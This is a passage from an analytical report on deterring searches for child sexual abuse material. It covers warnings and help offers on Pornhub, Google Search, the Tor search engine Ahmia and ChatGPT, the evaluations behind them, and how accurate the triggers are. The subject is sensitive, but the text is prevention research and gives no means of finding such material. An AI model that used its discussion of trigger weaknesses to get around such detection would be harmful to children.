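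Not every search that set off the warning was an attempt to find CSAM. Smith describes a married father who called the helpline because he feared prosecution. He said he had been looking for adult pornography about domination and suspected that a phrase suggesting a lack of consent had set off the warning. Smith and colleagues note that a broad trigger interrupts harmless behaviour, while a narrow one misses people who are looking for illegal material. The evaluation did not estimate how often either happened. A trigger that catches many innocent searches will make the warning look more effective, because people who never wanted CSAM will not search for it after seeing the warning.

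### From the chatbot to the helpline

The project's second aim was to get people to seek help, but very few chatbot users did. The starting point for measuring this is the IWF's count of 2.77 million displays.

| Step | Number | Share of displays | One for every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot displayed | 2,768,206 | 100% | 1 |
| User asked for information about Stop It Now | 1,656 | 0.06% | 1,700 displays |
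| User clicked through to the Stop It Now website | 490 | 0.018% | 5,600 displays |
| Contact with the helpline by phone or chat | 68 | 0.0025% | 41,000 displays |

The number of people who clicked through was about 30 per cent of the number who asked for information. The 68 contacts came from 46 people, whom helpline staff identified from notes that mentioned a chatbot or a warning. Some of these people may have seen a warning on another site, and other callers may not have said what prompted them to call.

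Almost everyone dropped out at the first step. One explanation is that the same people saw the chatbot repeatedly, so the 2.77 million displays represent far fewer individuals. Requests for information also fell faster over time than displays did, which suggests that users got used to the chatbot. The table leaves out people who ignored the chatbot and clicked the link in the warning. Chatbot referrals made up only about a fifth of new visitors to the page that Stop It Now set up for Aylo's British users.

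Some people who reached the helpline asked for help with their behaviour, several of them more than once. Others were panicking about the police, and some wanted staff to remove the warning so that they could keep browsing.

In a sample of 132 conversations, the chatbot responded poorly to about half of the users who typed messages. Most of them were angry or joking, but one asked why he was attracted to young girls, which was the subject the project existed to address. The chatbot followed a fixed script and could not respond to him as a counsellor would.

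### A new message on Google Search

Google shows a panel above its results for some sensitive subjects, such as suicide, and has had one for CSAM since November 2013. The CSAM panel appears when classifiers detect a search that combines something sexually explicit with a reference to a child, and Google supplements the classifiers with keyword lists. Between August 2024 and January 2025, the panel appeared for an average of 20 million searches a month, including those by people reading about a CSAM case in the news. Below the panel, Google removes abusive and sexual results and shows mostly news and educational pages.

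Until 2025 the panel mainly told people where they could report CSAM, which is of little use to someone looking for it. In March 2024 Google held a workshop with ten outside academics and practitioners to redesign the panel. The new version states that CSAM is illegal and harmful and has serious consequences, then offers anonymous, confidential help from a service in the user's country, with a button to visit the website or, in most countries, to call. Options for victims and people who want to report material appear lower down.

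Google launched the new panel in eleven regions on 12 February 2025. Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, evaluated the change in nine of them: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United States. They left out South Korea, where Google had found no help service to work with, and the United Kingdom, where the old panel already linked to Stop It Now.

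They took a 10 per cent random sample of sessions between 17 January and 20 May 2025 that included at least one search for CSAM. A session was a more or less continuous run of searches, lasting from a few minutes to a day. The outcome was whether the user searched for CSAM again in the same session. Because everyone in the sample had already made one such search, the study does not measure whether the panel kept people from starting.

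### How difference-in-differences works

The simplest analysis would compare repeat searches in the nine countries before and after 12 February. But they might have changed anyway, for example because of a news story or an update to Google's classifiers. Difference-in-differences, the method that Moneva and Leukfeldt used for the police adverts, deals with this by subtracting the change over the same weeks in places that did not get the new panel:

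effect = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Umbach and colleagues do not report the underlying rates of repeat searching, so the numbers in this example are invented:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with the new panel | 30.0% | 27.0% | −3.0 points |
| Comparison countries | 25.0% | 25.8% | +0.8 points |
| Estimated effect | | | −3.8 points |

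The method compares changes, so the two groups need not start at the same level. It relies on the parallel trends assumption, that repeat searching would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the new panel. Researchers cannot test this directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened in the nine countries without the panel, but they can check whether repeat searching changed by similar amounts in both groups before the launch.

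The comparison countries were Austria, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Umbach and colleagues chose them because nearly everyone there is online, Google handles more than 80 per cent of searches, CSAM laws are similar, and anonymous help is available. Google never showed a CSAM panel in these countries, only filtered results. The comparison still works if any effect of the old panel in the nine countries would have stayed the same.

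### The effect on repeat searches

Umbach and colleagues estimate that, after the launch, the share of sessions with a repeat search was 3.8 percentage points lower than it would have been with the old panel (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0). That means about 38 fewer people searched for CSAM again in the same session for every 1,000 who searched for it once.

The size of that effect depends on the share of people who searched again under the old panel. The new panel prevented about a fifth of repeat searching if that share was 18 per cent, as on Pornhub, but less than a tenth if it was 50 per cent. Google could settle this by publishing the share.

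The researchers checked the result in two further ways. When they kept only the European countries in the treated group, to match the all-European comparison group, the fall was larger, at 5.6 points. This implies a smaller effect in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. They also tried comparing people in the same country who used Google in different languages, such as English and Spanish speakers in the United States, because only some languages had the new panel. This comparison would have been valuable because users in the same country see much the same news and live under the same laws, but the researchers abandoned it because the two groups' trends were already diverging before the launch.

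The main estimate passed the test for parallel trends, but the test used less than four weeks of data from before the launch and could have missed a modest divergence. Earlier data no longer existed because Google deletes detailed records of sensitive searches after 90 days and the researchers chose the comparison countries only in mid-April.

About five weeks after the launch, the estimated effect shrank for two weeks. The researchers traced this to events in the comparison countries. A former Danish politician was arrested over CSAM, and Austrian police raided vigilantes who called themselves paedophile hunters. Curious people in both countries probably searched for the subject only once, which lowered the rate of repeat searching in the comparison group and made the new panel look less effective.

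In this case the error made Google's panel look less effective, but a big news story in the treated countries could just as easily have made it look more effective. The confidence interval is narrow because there were so many sessions. With only five comparison countries, though, one arrest could shift the result for two weeks, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

It is unclear from the study which part of the new panel caused the effect, because Google changed the wording, layout and links together. A new design may also attract attention through novelty alone. The estimated effect emerged after about two weeks and was steady from the seventh week, which is evidence against a brief novelty effect, but the data end after fourteen weeks. Smith and colleagues report that the click-through rate for the warning on Mega, a cloud storage service, has declined since its launch in May 2024.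 They also report that new versions of the warnings on Google and Bing, Microsoft's search engine, had regained users' attention in the past.

### Clicks and helpline traffic

In the nine countries, about 5,000 of the sampled sessions (0.73 per cent) included a click on a help button. In the United Kingdom, the rate rose from 0.5 per cent in the month before the launch to 1.7 per cent in the month after it. The British panel already had a Stop It Now button, so the rise came from the new wording and design rather than from adding a link. The British figures had no comparison group, but a threefold rise within two months is hard to attribute to anything else.

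The click-through rate on Google Search was about 40 times that of the Pornhub chatbot. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because Google users needed one click and Pornhub users first had to respond to a chatbot. Across all platforms that work with the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, about 1 per cent of the 70 million warnings shown in 2024 and 2025 led to a click. Some experts find that disappointingly low, according to The Morning's *More than 70 million warnings sent to people seeking child abuse material* (2026). Someone can stop searching without wanting help, so a low rate does not show that the warnings failed to deter.

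Umbach and colleagues also asked for the help services' visitor numbers. They used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the days before the launch and measures how far traffic departed from that trend afterwards.

| Country | Extra visitors a day after the launch | Visitors counted |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 58 | Everyone arriving from Google |
| United Kingdom | 33 | People arriving from the panel |
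| Canada | 6 | All visitors |
| Australia | 6 | People arriving from the panel |
| Ireland | 1 | People arriving from the panel |

All five increases were statistically significant. The German figure is very imprecise, with a plausible range from about 7 to 108, partly because the service was also advertising on social media. None of the five countries had a significant change in trend after the initial jump. The French service supplied weekly totals, which averaged about 70 visitors in the six weeks before the launch and 180 in the thirteen weeks after the launch week, but its traffic had already been rising.

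Outside Britain, these increases are mostly to be expected from a direct link at the top of a results page. They confirm that the clicks in Google's logs were real visits, but do not show how many visitors were at risk of offending or whether any changed their behaviour.

### What each design can establish

| | Pornhub | Google Search |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Chatbot added to an existing warning | New panel replaced an old one |
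| Comparison | Earlier months on the same site | Five countries that had no panel |
| Data from before the first warning | None | None |
| Length of a session | Up to several months | Up to a day |
| Could follow users to other sites | No | No |
| Who did the analysis | University researchers, with data from Aylo | Google staff and outside researchers |

Searches for CSAM on Pornhub became rarer while the warning was in place, and most sessions with one such search did not contain a second. The data cannot show that the warning was the cause. The Google study gives much better evidence of cause and effect, but only that a message about consequences and help stopped more people from searching again than a message about reporting did.

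Neither study measured how much a warning achieves compared with no warning. Google's comparison countries had no panel, but comparing their rates directly with those of the other countries would not separate the panel's effect from other differences between countries such as Norway and the United States. The best opportunity to measure this was in 2013, when Google and Bing introduced their first warnings. *Web-Based Health Services in Forensic Psychiatry* mentions a comparison with search engines that took no such steps, and Umbach and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that Google's first warning reduced searches. But Google and Bing also began removing the material itself in 2013, so the warnings may not have caused the reduction.

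The honeypot trials are still the best evidence on how showing a message compares with showing none. Notices above search results do not always change what people do next. *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (Cheng and Yom-Tov, 2019) found no link between helpline notices on Bing and Google and whether people searched for suicide again. That study was observational, and suicidal people have different reasons for searching, so it is only a caution against assuming that every notice works.

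Counting sessions instead of people biases the Pornhub result more than the Google one. On Pornhub, private windows and second devices hide repeat searches, which directly inflates the 82 per cent figure. On Google, they hide repeat searches in both groups of countries, before and after the launch, so subtracting one group's change from the other's removes much of the error. Google's figures still miss anyone who stopped for the evening and searched again the next day.

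Neither company could track users after they left its site. Google's logs look the same whether someone stopped searching after reading the panel or continued elsewhere.

The Google study also calls for some caution because three of its authors, including the lead author, work at Google, and its main result comes from Google's logs. Griffin Hunt, the second author, is a product manager for Google Search. He promoted the new panel's results in *More than 70 million attempts to access child sexual abuse imagery intercepted*, a press release from Nominet, which funds the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's work on warnings. Another author works for Stop It Now, one of the services that gained visitors. The paper does report its failed check and the Danish anomaly, which is somewhat reassuring. But outsiders cannot repeat the analysis, because Google says it cannot release the search data and the helplines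 are withholding theirs.

The Pornhub evaluators were independent of Aylo, but they relied on it for the search data, and Aylo chose the terms that counted as searches for CSAM. The field is also small, and Joel Scanlan and Richard Wortley are authors of both evaluations and of the honeypot trials, so the three main bodies of evidence for warnings come from overlapping groups of researchers.

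## Offering help when someone tries to misuse a product

A refusal or warning interrupts one attempt at misuse but doesn't change what the user wants. An offer of help gives them something else to do at that moment. Cornish and Clarke's table lists this under "assist compliance", with litter bins as an example. People drop less rubbish when a bin is within reach, and a link to an anonymous helpline on a warning page follows the same principle.

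A helpline link is only partly comparable to a litter bin, because the bin solves the whole problem and the link only begins help that may take months. In Cornish and Clarke's terms, a warning affects an event decision, such as whether to make one search, while counselling affects the slower process of involvement in crime. The offer of help is therefore situational in its timing, but the help itself is meant to change the person.

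The timing matters because people who look for CSAM seldom approach a service on their own. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a considerable proportion of them are willing to change, but that shame and fear of prosecution hold them back. They are also a more varied group than the usual warnings suggest. Safe Online reports that loneliness and boredom, as well as a sexual interest in children, lead people to CSAM. A message shown when they look for it can reach those who would never think they needed a helpline.

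### Helplines and self-help courses

Most of the links in these warnings lead to a helpline or a self-help course. On a helpline such as Stop It Now, people can talk to trained staff without having to give their names. A self-help course is a set of online exercises that people can work through alone. ReDirection, a free and anonymous course from the Finnish charity Protect Children, aims to help people control the urge to view sexual images of children.

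The best evidence that a course can reduce offending comes from a randomised trial by Lätth, Landgren and colleagues (2022), *Effects of internet-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy*. They recruited 160 people on the dark web, which people reach through anonymising software. Half took an eight-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change the thoughts and habits behind a behaviour, and the other half took a placebo course. Time spent viewing CSAM fell more in the therapy group, but the difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

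The participants reported their own viewing. They had all volunteered for treatment and had support from a therapist during the course, so someone who follows a link from a warning page and works alone may well benefit less than they did.

Evidence on helplines is weaker. A 2014 study of Stop It Now by NatCen, a British social research institute, drew on users' accounts. Many said it had helped them change their behaviour, but the study had no comparison group, and callers who hang up early rarely take part in research. Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe both prevention programmes and helplines as effective in reducing risk, but the only study they cite for this is the 2022 trial, which tested a course.

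### The dark web trial

Ó Ciardha and colleagues tested which messages lead people to click on an offer of help. Their trial ran on Ahmia, a search engine for sites on Tor, a network that hides users' locations and identities. Ahmia handles about 140,000 searches a day. It blocks any search that contains one of 1,281 listed terms and shows a page offering help instead of results. The list includes ordinary sexual terms because on Ahmia such searches are strongly associated with attempts to find CSAM. In a survey on the site, 76 per cent of people looking for CSAM were male and 45 per cent were aged 18 to 24. A significant number were under 18.

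For 70 days from 23 June 2025, Ahmia showed its existing help page. For the next 70 days, from 1 September to 9 November, it showed a redesigned page with one of nine messages about ReDirection. Eight of them combined a theme with a negative or a positive framing:

| Theme | Negative version | Positive version |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Viewing puts you at risk of arrest and may cost you your job, relationships or freedom | Getting help may reduce that risk and let you keep them |
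| Harm | Searching and viewing add to the harm to children | Getting help is one way to stop the cycle of harm |
| Control | Don't dwell on the barriers to getting help | Getting anonymous help is easier than you think |
| Distress | Searching is likely to cause you shame, guilt and anxiety | Getting help can take those feelings away |

The ninth message was neutral and only stated that ReDirection aims to help people stop viewing sexual images of children.

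On most days Ahmia showed everyone the same message, changing it daily. Every tenth day it picked messages at random. Each message had seven days to itself, one for each day of the week, and there were seven random days. The random days provide the strongest evidence, because on the other days a news story or police operation could have affected the results for one message and not another.

Over the 140 days, people made 19.6 million searches. About 3.1 million of them (15.8 per cent) set off a warning, and the warnings drew 386,497 clicks on links to help. The click-through rate rose in stages:

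| Page and message | Click-through rate |
|---|---|
| Old page, June to August | 8.73% |
| New page, neutral message, random days | 12.17% |
| New page, all messages, whole campaign | 15.67% |
| New page, negative harm message, random days | About 19.6% |

The last figure follows from the odds ratio of 1.76 that Ó Ciardha and colleagues report for that message against the neutral one. The other seven messages also did better than the neutral one, and the weakest had an odds ratio of 1.12. The positive harm message came second, the messages about law and control were in the middle, and those about distress did worst.

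The result for the neutral message gives an estimate of how much the new design contributed. The old page had stacked several panels that looked like search results, while the new one gave ReDirection a single prominent panel. Even with neutral wording, the rate was about 3.4 points higher than on the old page, roughly half of the total rise from 8.73 to 15.67 per cent. Ó Ciardha and colleagues treat this estimate as tentative because the two figures come from different months.

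The eight themed messages all ended with the same sentence, an invitation to take the first step to change by using ReDirection. The neutral message left it out, so some of the themed messages' advantage over it may come from that sentence and not from their themes. This does not affect the ranking of the themes against each other.

The confidence intervals are probably too narrow because Ahmia keeps no record linking one search to another. A person who searched ten times on a random day counted as ten separate cases and may have seen several of the messages. Ahmia's founder, Juha Nurmi, is also one of the researchers, and two others work for Protect Children, which runs the course the messages advertised. The Home Office paid for the project.

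### Why the harm message did best

Safe Online reports that people in Ó Ciardha's earlier surveys expected messages about relieving distress and having control to do most to encourage help-seeking, but the messages about distress came last on Ahmia.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues suggest that a warning works partly by interrupting the reader. Someone searching is pursuing a goal, and a blunt statement about children may break their concentration better than a reassuring one. They also point out that getting help can feel risky to the reader because it involves stigma and uncertainty. When it does, promising benefits may work no better than warning of harm.

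The setting may also matter, because threats of detection are less credible on Tor, whereas the harm to a child is the same however well the viewer is hidden. The harm message on Ahmia also concerned children. The harm messages on the fake pornography site concerned the viewers themselves or the adult women shown, and they deterred the fewest people. The trial did not test any of these explanations. The differences between the eight messages were modest, and the gap between negative and positive wording could be due to chance, so the same text may not work best on another service.

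### No detectable fall in searches

The new messages did not measurably reduce flagged searches, which made up 15.8 per cent of all searches both before and during the campaign. No message had a reliably different effect from the neutral one. The odds of a flagged search fell by an estimated 8 per cent at the launch, but the plausible range ran from a 25 per cent fall to a 13 per cent rise, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

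Ahmia had warned people throughout, so the trial compared one warning with another. Searches for CSAM on the site had already fallen by 57.7 per cent between 2017 and 2024, while total searches doubled, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues think there may have been little room for a further fall. The daily rotation would also have hidden any lasting effect of a particular message. If Monday's message persuaded someone to stop for good, searches would have fallen equally on Tuesday and Wednesday, when the site showed other messages.

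### Why so many people clicked

The rate on Ahmia was about 20 times the 0.73 per cent on Google Search, and the gap with Pornhub's chatbot was far larger. Ó Ciardha and colleagues did not investigate why, but several differences between the services probably contributed.

Ahmia's help page replaced the search results, whereas Google still shows news and educational pages under its panel, and Pornhub users could go back to legal videos. Google's panel also appears to people reading about a court case, few of whom need help. Ahmia's users had installed special software and then searched for banned terms, which suggests a more deliberate interest, although the list of terms is broad.

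Anonymity probably helped too, because a person who fears prosecution risks less by clicking a help link in Tor than in an ordinary browser. ReDirection also has a version that people can open without leaving Tor.

Some visitors may have clicked the link to see where it led, not because they wanted help. They had expected search results and found a page with a prominent link instead. Earlier campaigns by Protect Children give some reason to suspect this. Safe Online reports that by February 2024 those campaigns had sent more than 110,000 people to help resources and more than 460,000 to surveys. Filling in an anonymous survey takes much less commitment than starting a course.

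### From a click to a change in behaviour

At the old click rate, the 1.66 million warnings shown during the campaign would have produced about 145,000 clicks, but they produced about 260,000. The trial measured nothing after the click, so it is unknown how many of the extra 115,000 led to anything. Ó Ciardha and colleagues recommend that later studies record how long people stay on the help pages and which exercises they do.

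Suppose, for illustration, that every three recorded clicks came from two people, that one in twenty of those people began the course, and that one in five of those who began finished it. The extra 115,000 clicks would then represent about 77,000 people, of whom 3,800 began the course and 770 finished. If the course had the same modest effect as the one in the 2022 trial, most of the 770 would view somewhat less CSAM, and some would stop. That could still justify a change of wording that cost almost nothing, though it would help far fewer people than the number of clicks suggests.

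Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) adds a survey of more than 6,000 people who were searching for CSAM. Of those who had seen a warning, 17 per cent said they had clicked for help or information, and three in four said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it. The second figure does not show how many did each, and reflecting is much easier than changing. The respondents were still searching for CSAM when they answered, so any changes they had made had not stopped them.

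### The Redirect Method for violent extremism

Efforts to prevent terrorism have also reached people as they search. Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online threats, and Moonshot, a British counter-extremism company, developed the Redirect Method, which is unrelated to the ReDirection course. In a 2016 pilot, they placed adverts beside the results when people searched for material from Islamic State. The adverts led to playlists of existing YouTube videos that undermined the group's recruiting claims, such as religious debates and reports from people who had lived under its rule. Over eight weeks, about 300,000 people watched more than half a million minutes of video, an average of less than two minutes each.

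In 2018 Todd Helmus and Kurt Klein examined American campaigns of this kind in *Assessing Outcomes of Online Campaigns Countering Violent Extremism*, a report for the research institute RAND. They found that people clicked on the adverts about as often as on ordinary commercial ones. They could not establish whether the videos changed viewers' opinions or conduct, which would have required following or surveying them.

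The evidence therefore has the same limit as the evidence from Ahmia, and the offer is weaker because a playlist can't reply or arrange support. Facebook's version, which began in 2019, was closer to a helpline. It directed Americans who searched for white supremacist terms to Life After Hate, an organisation that former extremists set up to help others leave.

### Referring chatbot users to support

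A chatbot can use much more information than a search term, and it can respond to what the person says. The best-developed referral system is for mental health crises. ThroughLine, a small New Zealand company, has worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When a company's system flags a user as at risk of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder, ThroughLine matches the user with a nearby service run by people. ThroughLine constantly checks the 1,600 helplines in its network, which covers 180 countries.

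In April 2026 ThroughLine said that it wanted to extend this to violent extremism, according to Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026). The tool would probably combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to mental health services. ThroughLine was testing the technology but had set no release date. It was also discussing guidance with the Christchurch Call, an initiative that began after a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in New Zealand in 2019. An adviser to the initiative hoped to offer the tool to parents and gaming forum moderators, so chatbot companies may not be its first users.

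Elliot Taylor, ThroughLine's founder, argues against simply ending such conversations. He says people tell a chatbot things they would be too embarrassed to tell a person, and if it shuts the conversation down, "that person might still be without support". This concern is plausible, although no study has compared referred users with refused ones. Henry Fraser, an AI researcher at Queensland University of Technology, told Reuters that the outcome may depend on follow-up and on the quality of the services users are referred to. ThroughLine had not decided what follow-up would involve, or whether it would ever alert the authorities.

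Deciding whom to refer is harder for extremism than for CSAM, because anger about politics is legal and common. The Christchurch Call Foundation faced this problem when it tested 11 chatbots for its Elevate benchmark. Mackenzie Rice, an adviser to the foundation, described the test in an interview with Jankowicz (2026), *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*. In some scenarios the user asked for information, and the chatbot had to recognise when to decline. In others the user voiced a grievance, and the chatbot had to avoid pushing them further towards an extremist view.

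Human judges assessed the conversations, and a chatbot failed a scenario if most judges failed it. The foundation did not require unanimity because people disagree about where harm begins at such an early stage. The same disagreement would arise if a referral tool were used with real users. A mistaken offer of support does the user less harm than a mistaken report to the police, so a company could reasonably set a lower threshold for referral. However, people who are merely angry may take the offer as an accusation.

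### Disclosures of abuse

Users also tell chatbots about abuse that has already happened. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have jointly commissioned guidance on responding to disclosures of child sexual exploitation and abuse in AI systems, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The guidance comes from the Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies that works against online child sexual abuse.

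Different disclosures of abuse call for different replies. A child may describe what an adult is doing to them, perhaps on a device that the adult can read. An adult may recall abuse from their own childhood, or a parent may suspect a relative. Someone else may confess to an offence or say they are afraid of committing one. A victim's account can contain many of the same words as a misuse attempt, so a crude keyword trigger could show the victim a warning about prosecution or lock the account they were using to ask for help.

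The same companies report child sexual exploitation to the authorities, which complicates offering help. A report may give a child in danger the help they need, while mentioning the police may stop someone who admits to thoughts but no offence from saying more. A shared standard would at least keep the reply from depending on which chatbot the person uses.

### Capacity, competence and leniency

One objection to all these schemes is that the services could not handle the demand. Ahmia's warnings drew about 3,700 clicks a day during the campaign, and Ahmia has far fewer users than Google or ChatGPT. If even one click in a hundred led to a call, a helpline would have 37 more conversations a day from Ahmia alone. An unanswered call may be worse than no offer of help, because the person has finally asked for it and nobody has responded.

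A self-help course avoids most of the staffing problem, since it can serve thousands of people at little extra cost. A company can therefore list the course first, as the Ahmia page did with ReDirection, and keep the helpline for people who want to talk. Protect Children calls for investment in anonymous support alongside the warnings. An AI company that sends people to a charity could pay for the additional staff and stagger the launch by country so that the charity can prepare for the demand.

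Another objection is that an AI company is not a clinician and should not act like one. Referring the user to a specialist service largely answers this, but the product still has to make the referral. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research which found that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to direct people to resources. A fixed rule that shows the link whenever the trigger goes off would be more dependable than letting the model decide.

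The objection has more force when the chatbot itself provides the support. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *Chatbot* page describes plans for a generative AI version of the Pornhub chatbot, because the scripted one could offer only limited help. The charity also hopes to adapt it to other platforms and languages, and perhaps to aim it at the small group of users who ignored the warnings. The script failed the man who asked why he was attracted to young girls. A generative version could respond to him, but it could also give him bad advice in a confident tone, and the charity's clinicians would not have approved each sentence as they did with the script. A trial would have to check the quality of its answers as well as the number of referrals.

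A company can offer help to someone who has just asked for CSAM and still refuse the request, suspend the account and report the user, though some people object that the offer looks lenient. ChatGPT's warning pauses the account but keeps specialist support available. On the fake pornography site, the offer of help deterred people about as well as the plain police message, so a company need not give up deterrence to include it. If a course leads someone to view less CSAM, children benefit whether or not the viewer deserved the help.

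Combining help with enforcement makes the help harder to trust. On Ahmia, nobody could tell who had clicked. A chatbot user is usually logged in, and the company offering the link also files the reports, so a frightened user has good reason to suspect that a click will be treated as an admission. The company could reduce that fear by opening the help service's site without passing on any account details. If it also promised that asking for help would not lead to a report, it may not be able to keep that promise when the police ask for its records.

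## Warnings and suspensions inside ChatGPT and other assistants

Since November 2026, ChatGPT has answered requests for sexual material involving children with a refusal, a warning message, an offer of help and a short suspension. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published on 16 November, states that the purpose is to interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help. These measures use techniques from four of Cornish and Clarke's five groups.

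### The ChatGPT measure step by step

When OpenAI's systems flag a request, ChatGPT refuses it and shows the warning, which states that sexualising children harms them even when the material is AI-generated, explains the consequences and directs the user to specialist help. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), the company already had classifiers checking text, images and audio in real time, alongside human reviewers.

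Newsroom America reports that OpenAI then removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours, but keeps the specialist support available. If the user tries again, OpenAI may impose longer restrictions and eventually close the account or report the user to the authorities.

| Step | Technique | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Systems flag the request | Strengthen formal surveillance | Increase the risks |
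| ChatGPT refuses | Deny benefits | Reduce the rewards |
| Warning states the harm and the consequences | Alert conscience, post instructions | Remove excuses |
| Warning directs the user to help | Assist compliance | Remove excuses |
| OpenAI removes the conversation | Deny benefits | Reduce the rewards |
| OpenAI pauses access for 24 hours | Control access | Increase the effort |
| OpenAI extends the limits or closes the account | Control access | Increase the effort |
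| OpenAI reports the user | Strengthen formal surveillance | Increase the risks |

The sentence about AI-generated material counters the excuse that a generated image hurts no one. Its claim is about children in general, so it can be true even when the request concerns an invented child. But it is more abstract than a statement about a particular victim, and a sceptical user may not accept it without an explanation.

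The message combines deterrence with referral to help, two functions that researchers often treat separately. *How to implement online warnings to prevent use of CSAM* (2023), an Australian Institute of Criminology paper, distinguishes deterrence content, which tells users that the material is illegal, from referral messages, which direct them to treatment. The honeypot trials tested threats and offers of help one at a time, so they don't show whether a combined message works better or worse than either alone.

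When the conversation is removed, a user who wants to reword the request has to start again without the earlier messages. The user also loses any legitimate work in the same conversation. OpenAI presumably keeps its own copy, since it advises developers who report CSAM to keep records of the incident.

The pause gives the warning an immediate consequence. OpenAI's older warnings were slower and vaguer. Cyber Daily describes an email telling a ChatGPT user that the company's systems had flagged some requests and that further problems could end the user's access. The quoted passages don't identify the request or the rule. An email also arrives after the moment of intent has passed, but the new message appears while the user is still at the screen.

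A day without access may be long enough for a passing temptation to fade, but it only delays someone with a plan. When their access returns, users may also conclude that a first attempt has almost no consequences. The warning can prevent this by stating plainly what will happen after a second attempt.

It is unclear which requests lead to a warning and which to an immediate ban. In 2025 OpenAI said that it banned anyone who tried to generate or upload CSAM. In its content moderation report for 2024, OpenAI said that penalties depend on the severity of the violation and the user's record, and gave uploading CSAM as grounds for closing an account. A sequence that begins with a one-day pause is milder, so it probably applies to less serious requests. If so, the worst offenders are banned without seeing the warning, which would partly explain a low rate of repeat attempts among the people who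 do see it.

OpenAI drew on advice from Protect Children, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, Caoilte Ó Ciardha and Joel Scanlan. Scanlan also independently evaluated a trial, though it is unclear which. Newsroom America calls it "a trial of deterrent messages", which could mean the Ahmia trial or the Pornhub chatbot, since Scanlan worked on both evaluations. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) calls it "a trial of the deterrent messages", which suggests that OpenAI had tested its own wording on ChatGPT users. Neither account gives a result. If OpenAI did run a trial in ChatGPT, its findings would be more relevant to chatbots than any findings from search engines.

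### Ending conversations

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced a more gradual response to signs of violence. Constantin reports that ChatGPT will be able to close a conversation automatically when a user seems preoccupied with violence or with badly hurting someone. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the user's account. The company said the safeguards would start to reach users within a few weeks.

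One flagged request for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) can lead to a pause, but a pause over violence requires several ended chats. This difference makes sense because people have few innocent reasons to ask for CSAM and many to discuss violence. A fixation on violence also shows only over a series of messages, so the trigger has to be based on a pattern.

The same announcement included a limit that applies to everyone without a trigger. ChatGPT will answer questions about earlier mass attacks and their perpetrators more sparingly, even if other websites carry the same facts. It will not reconstruct an attack or compare in detail how much harm different attacks caused. In Cornish and Clarke's terms, this discourages imitation. The user's reason for asking makes no difference, so a historian gets the same reduced answer as an admirer of the attacker. ChatGPT will also withhold practical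 information about weapons and security systems from teenagers, even when a question looks harmless.

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 the ability to end conversations. It did so mainly because it was exploring whether AI models might have a welfare worth protecting, not to prevent crime. Opus 4 had shown signs of apparent distress when users persisted with harmful requests. Anthropic intended the ability as a last resort, after several failed attempts to redirect the user. The user cannot continue the conversation but can start another at once, so the measure adds little effort to misuse.

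Anthropic also instructed Claude not to end a conversation when the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. OpenAI, by contrast, plans to end conversations about violence, at least when users dwell on hurting someone without posing an immediate threat. Ending the chat stops the model from reinforcing the user's fixation and may signal that the company has noticed. Elliot Taylor of ThroughLine objects to ending such conversations because continuing them leaves a chance to calm the person or refer them to help. A company could keep both benefits by ending the discussion of violence while leaving a support service open in the same window, as ChatGPT does during a CSAM pause.

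Temporary suspension predates 2026. In April 2023, Snap said it would temporarily restrict users who misused My AI, the chatbot in its Snapchat app. Google's best-documented warning is still the panel on its search engine. Google also offers other companies a tool called the Content Safety API, which ranks images and videos by how likely they are to contain CSAM so that reviewers can look at the most suspicious first.

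Many assistants run on another company's model, and their developers must decide whether to show warnings. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* tells developers to begin with clear rules, a way for users to report abuse, and an identifier that links each request to one user. It lists warning messages among the steps to consider "when you are ready to do more". *Online Warning Messages for CSAM Prevention* (Insoll, Scanlan and colleagues, 2025) found that the use of such warnings was uneven, so a user of a small image generator may well see none.

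### Errors in the trigger

A warning can only be as well aimed as its trigger. Two numbers describe how accurate a trigger is. Sensitivity is the share of real misuse attempts that it flags, and specificity is the share of other sessions that it correctly leaves alone. A company also needs to know how many of its flags are right, which statisticians call precision. If *p* is the share of sessions that contain a misuse attempt, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the specificity, then

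precision = *s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *p*))

Suppose that 0.15 per cent of sessions are misuse attempts, and that the trigger has a sensitivity of 99 per cent and a specificity of 99.5 per cent. These are invented figures, and the first is a little higher than the share of searches that set off the warning on Pornhub in Britain. A million sessions would divide as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
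|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse attempts | 1,485 | 15 | 1,500 |
| Other sessions | 4,993 | 993,507 | 998,500 |
| Total | 6,478 | 993,522 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,485 of the 6,478 flags, about 23 per cent, are correct. The trigger wrongly flags just one innocent session in 200, but innocent sessions are so common that false flags outnumber correct ones by more than three to one.

| Share of sessions that are misuse attempts | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags that are right |
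|---|---|---|---|
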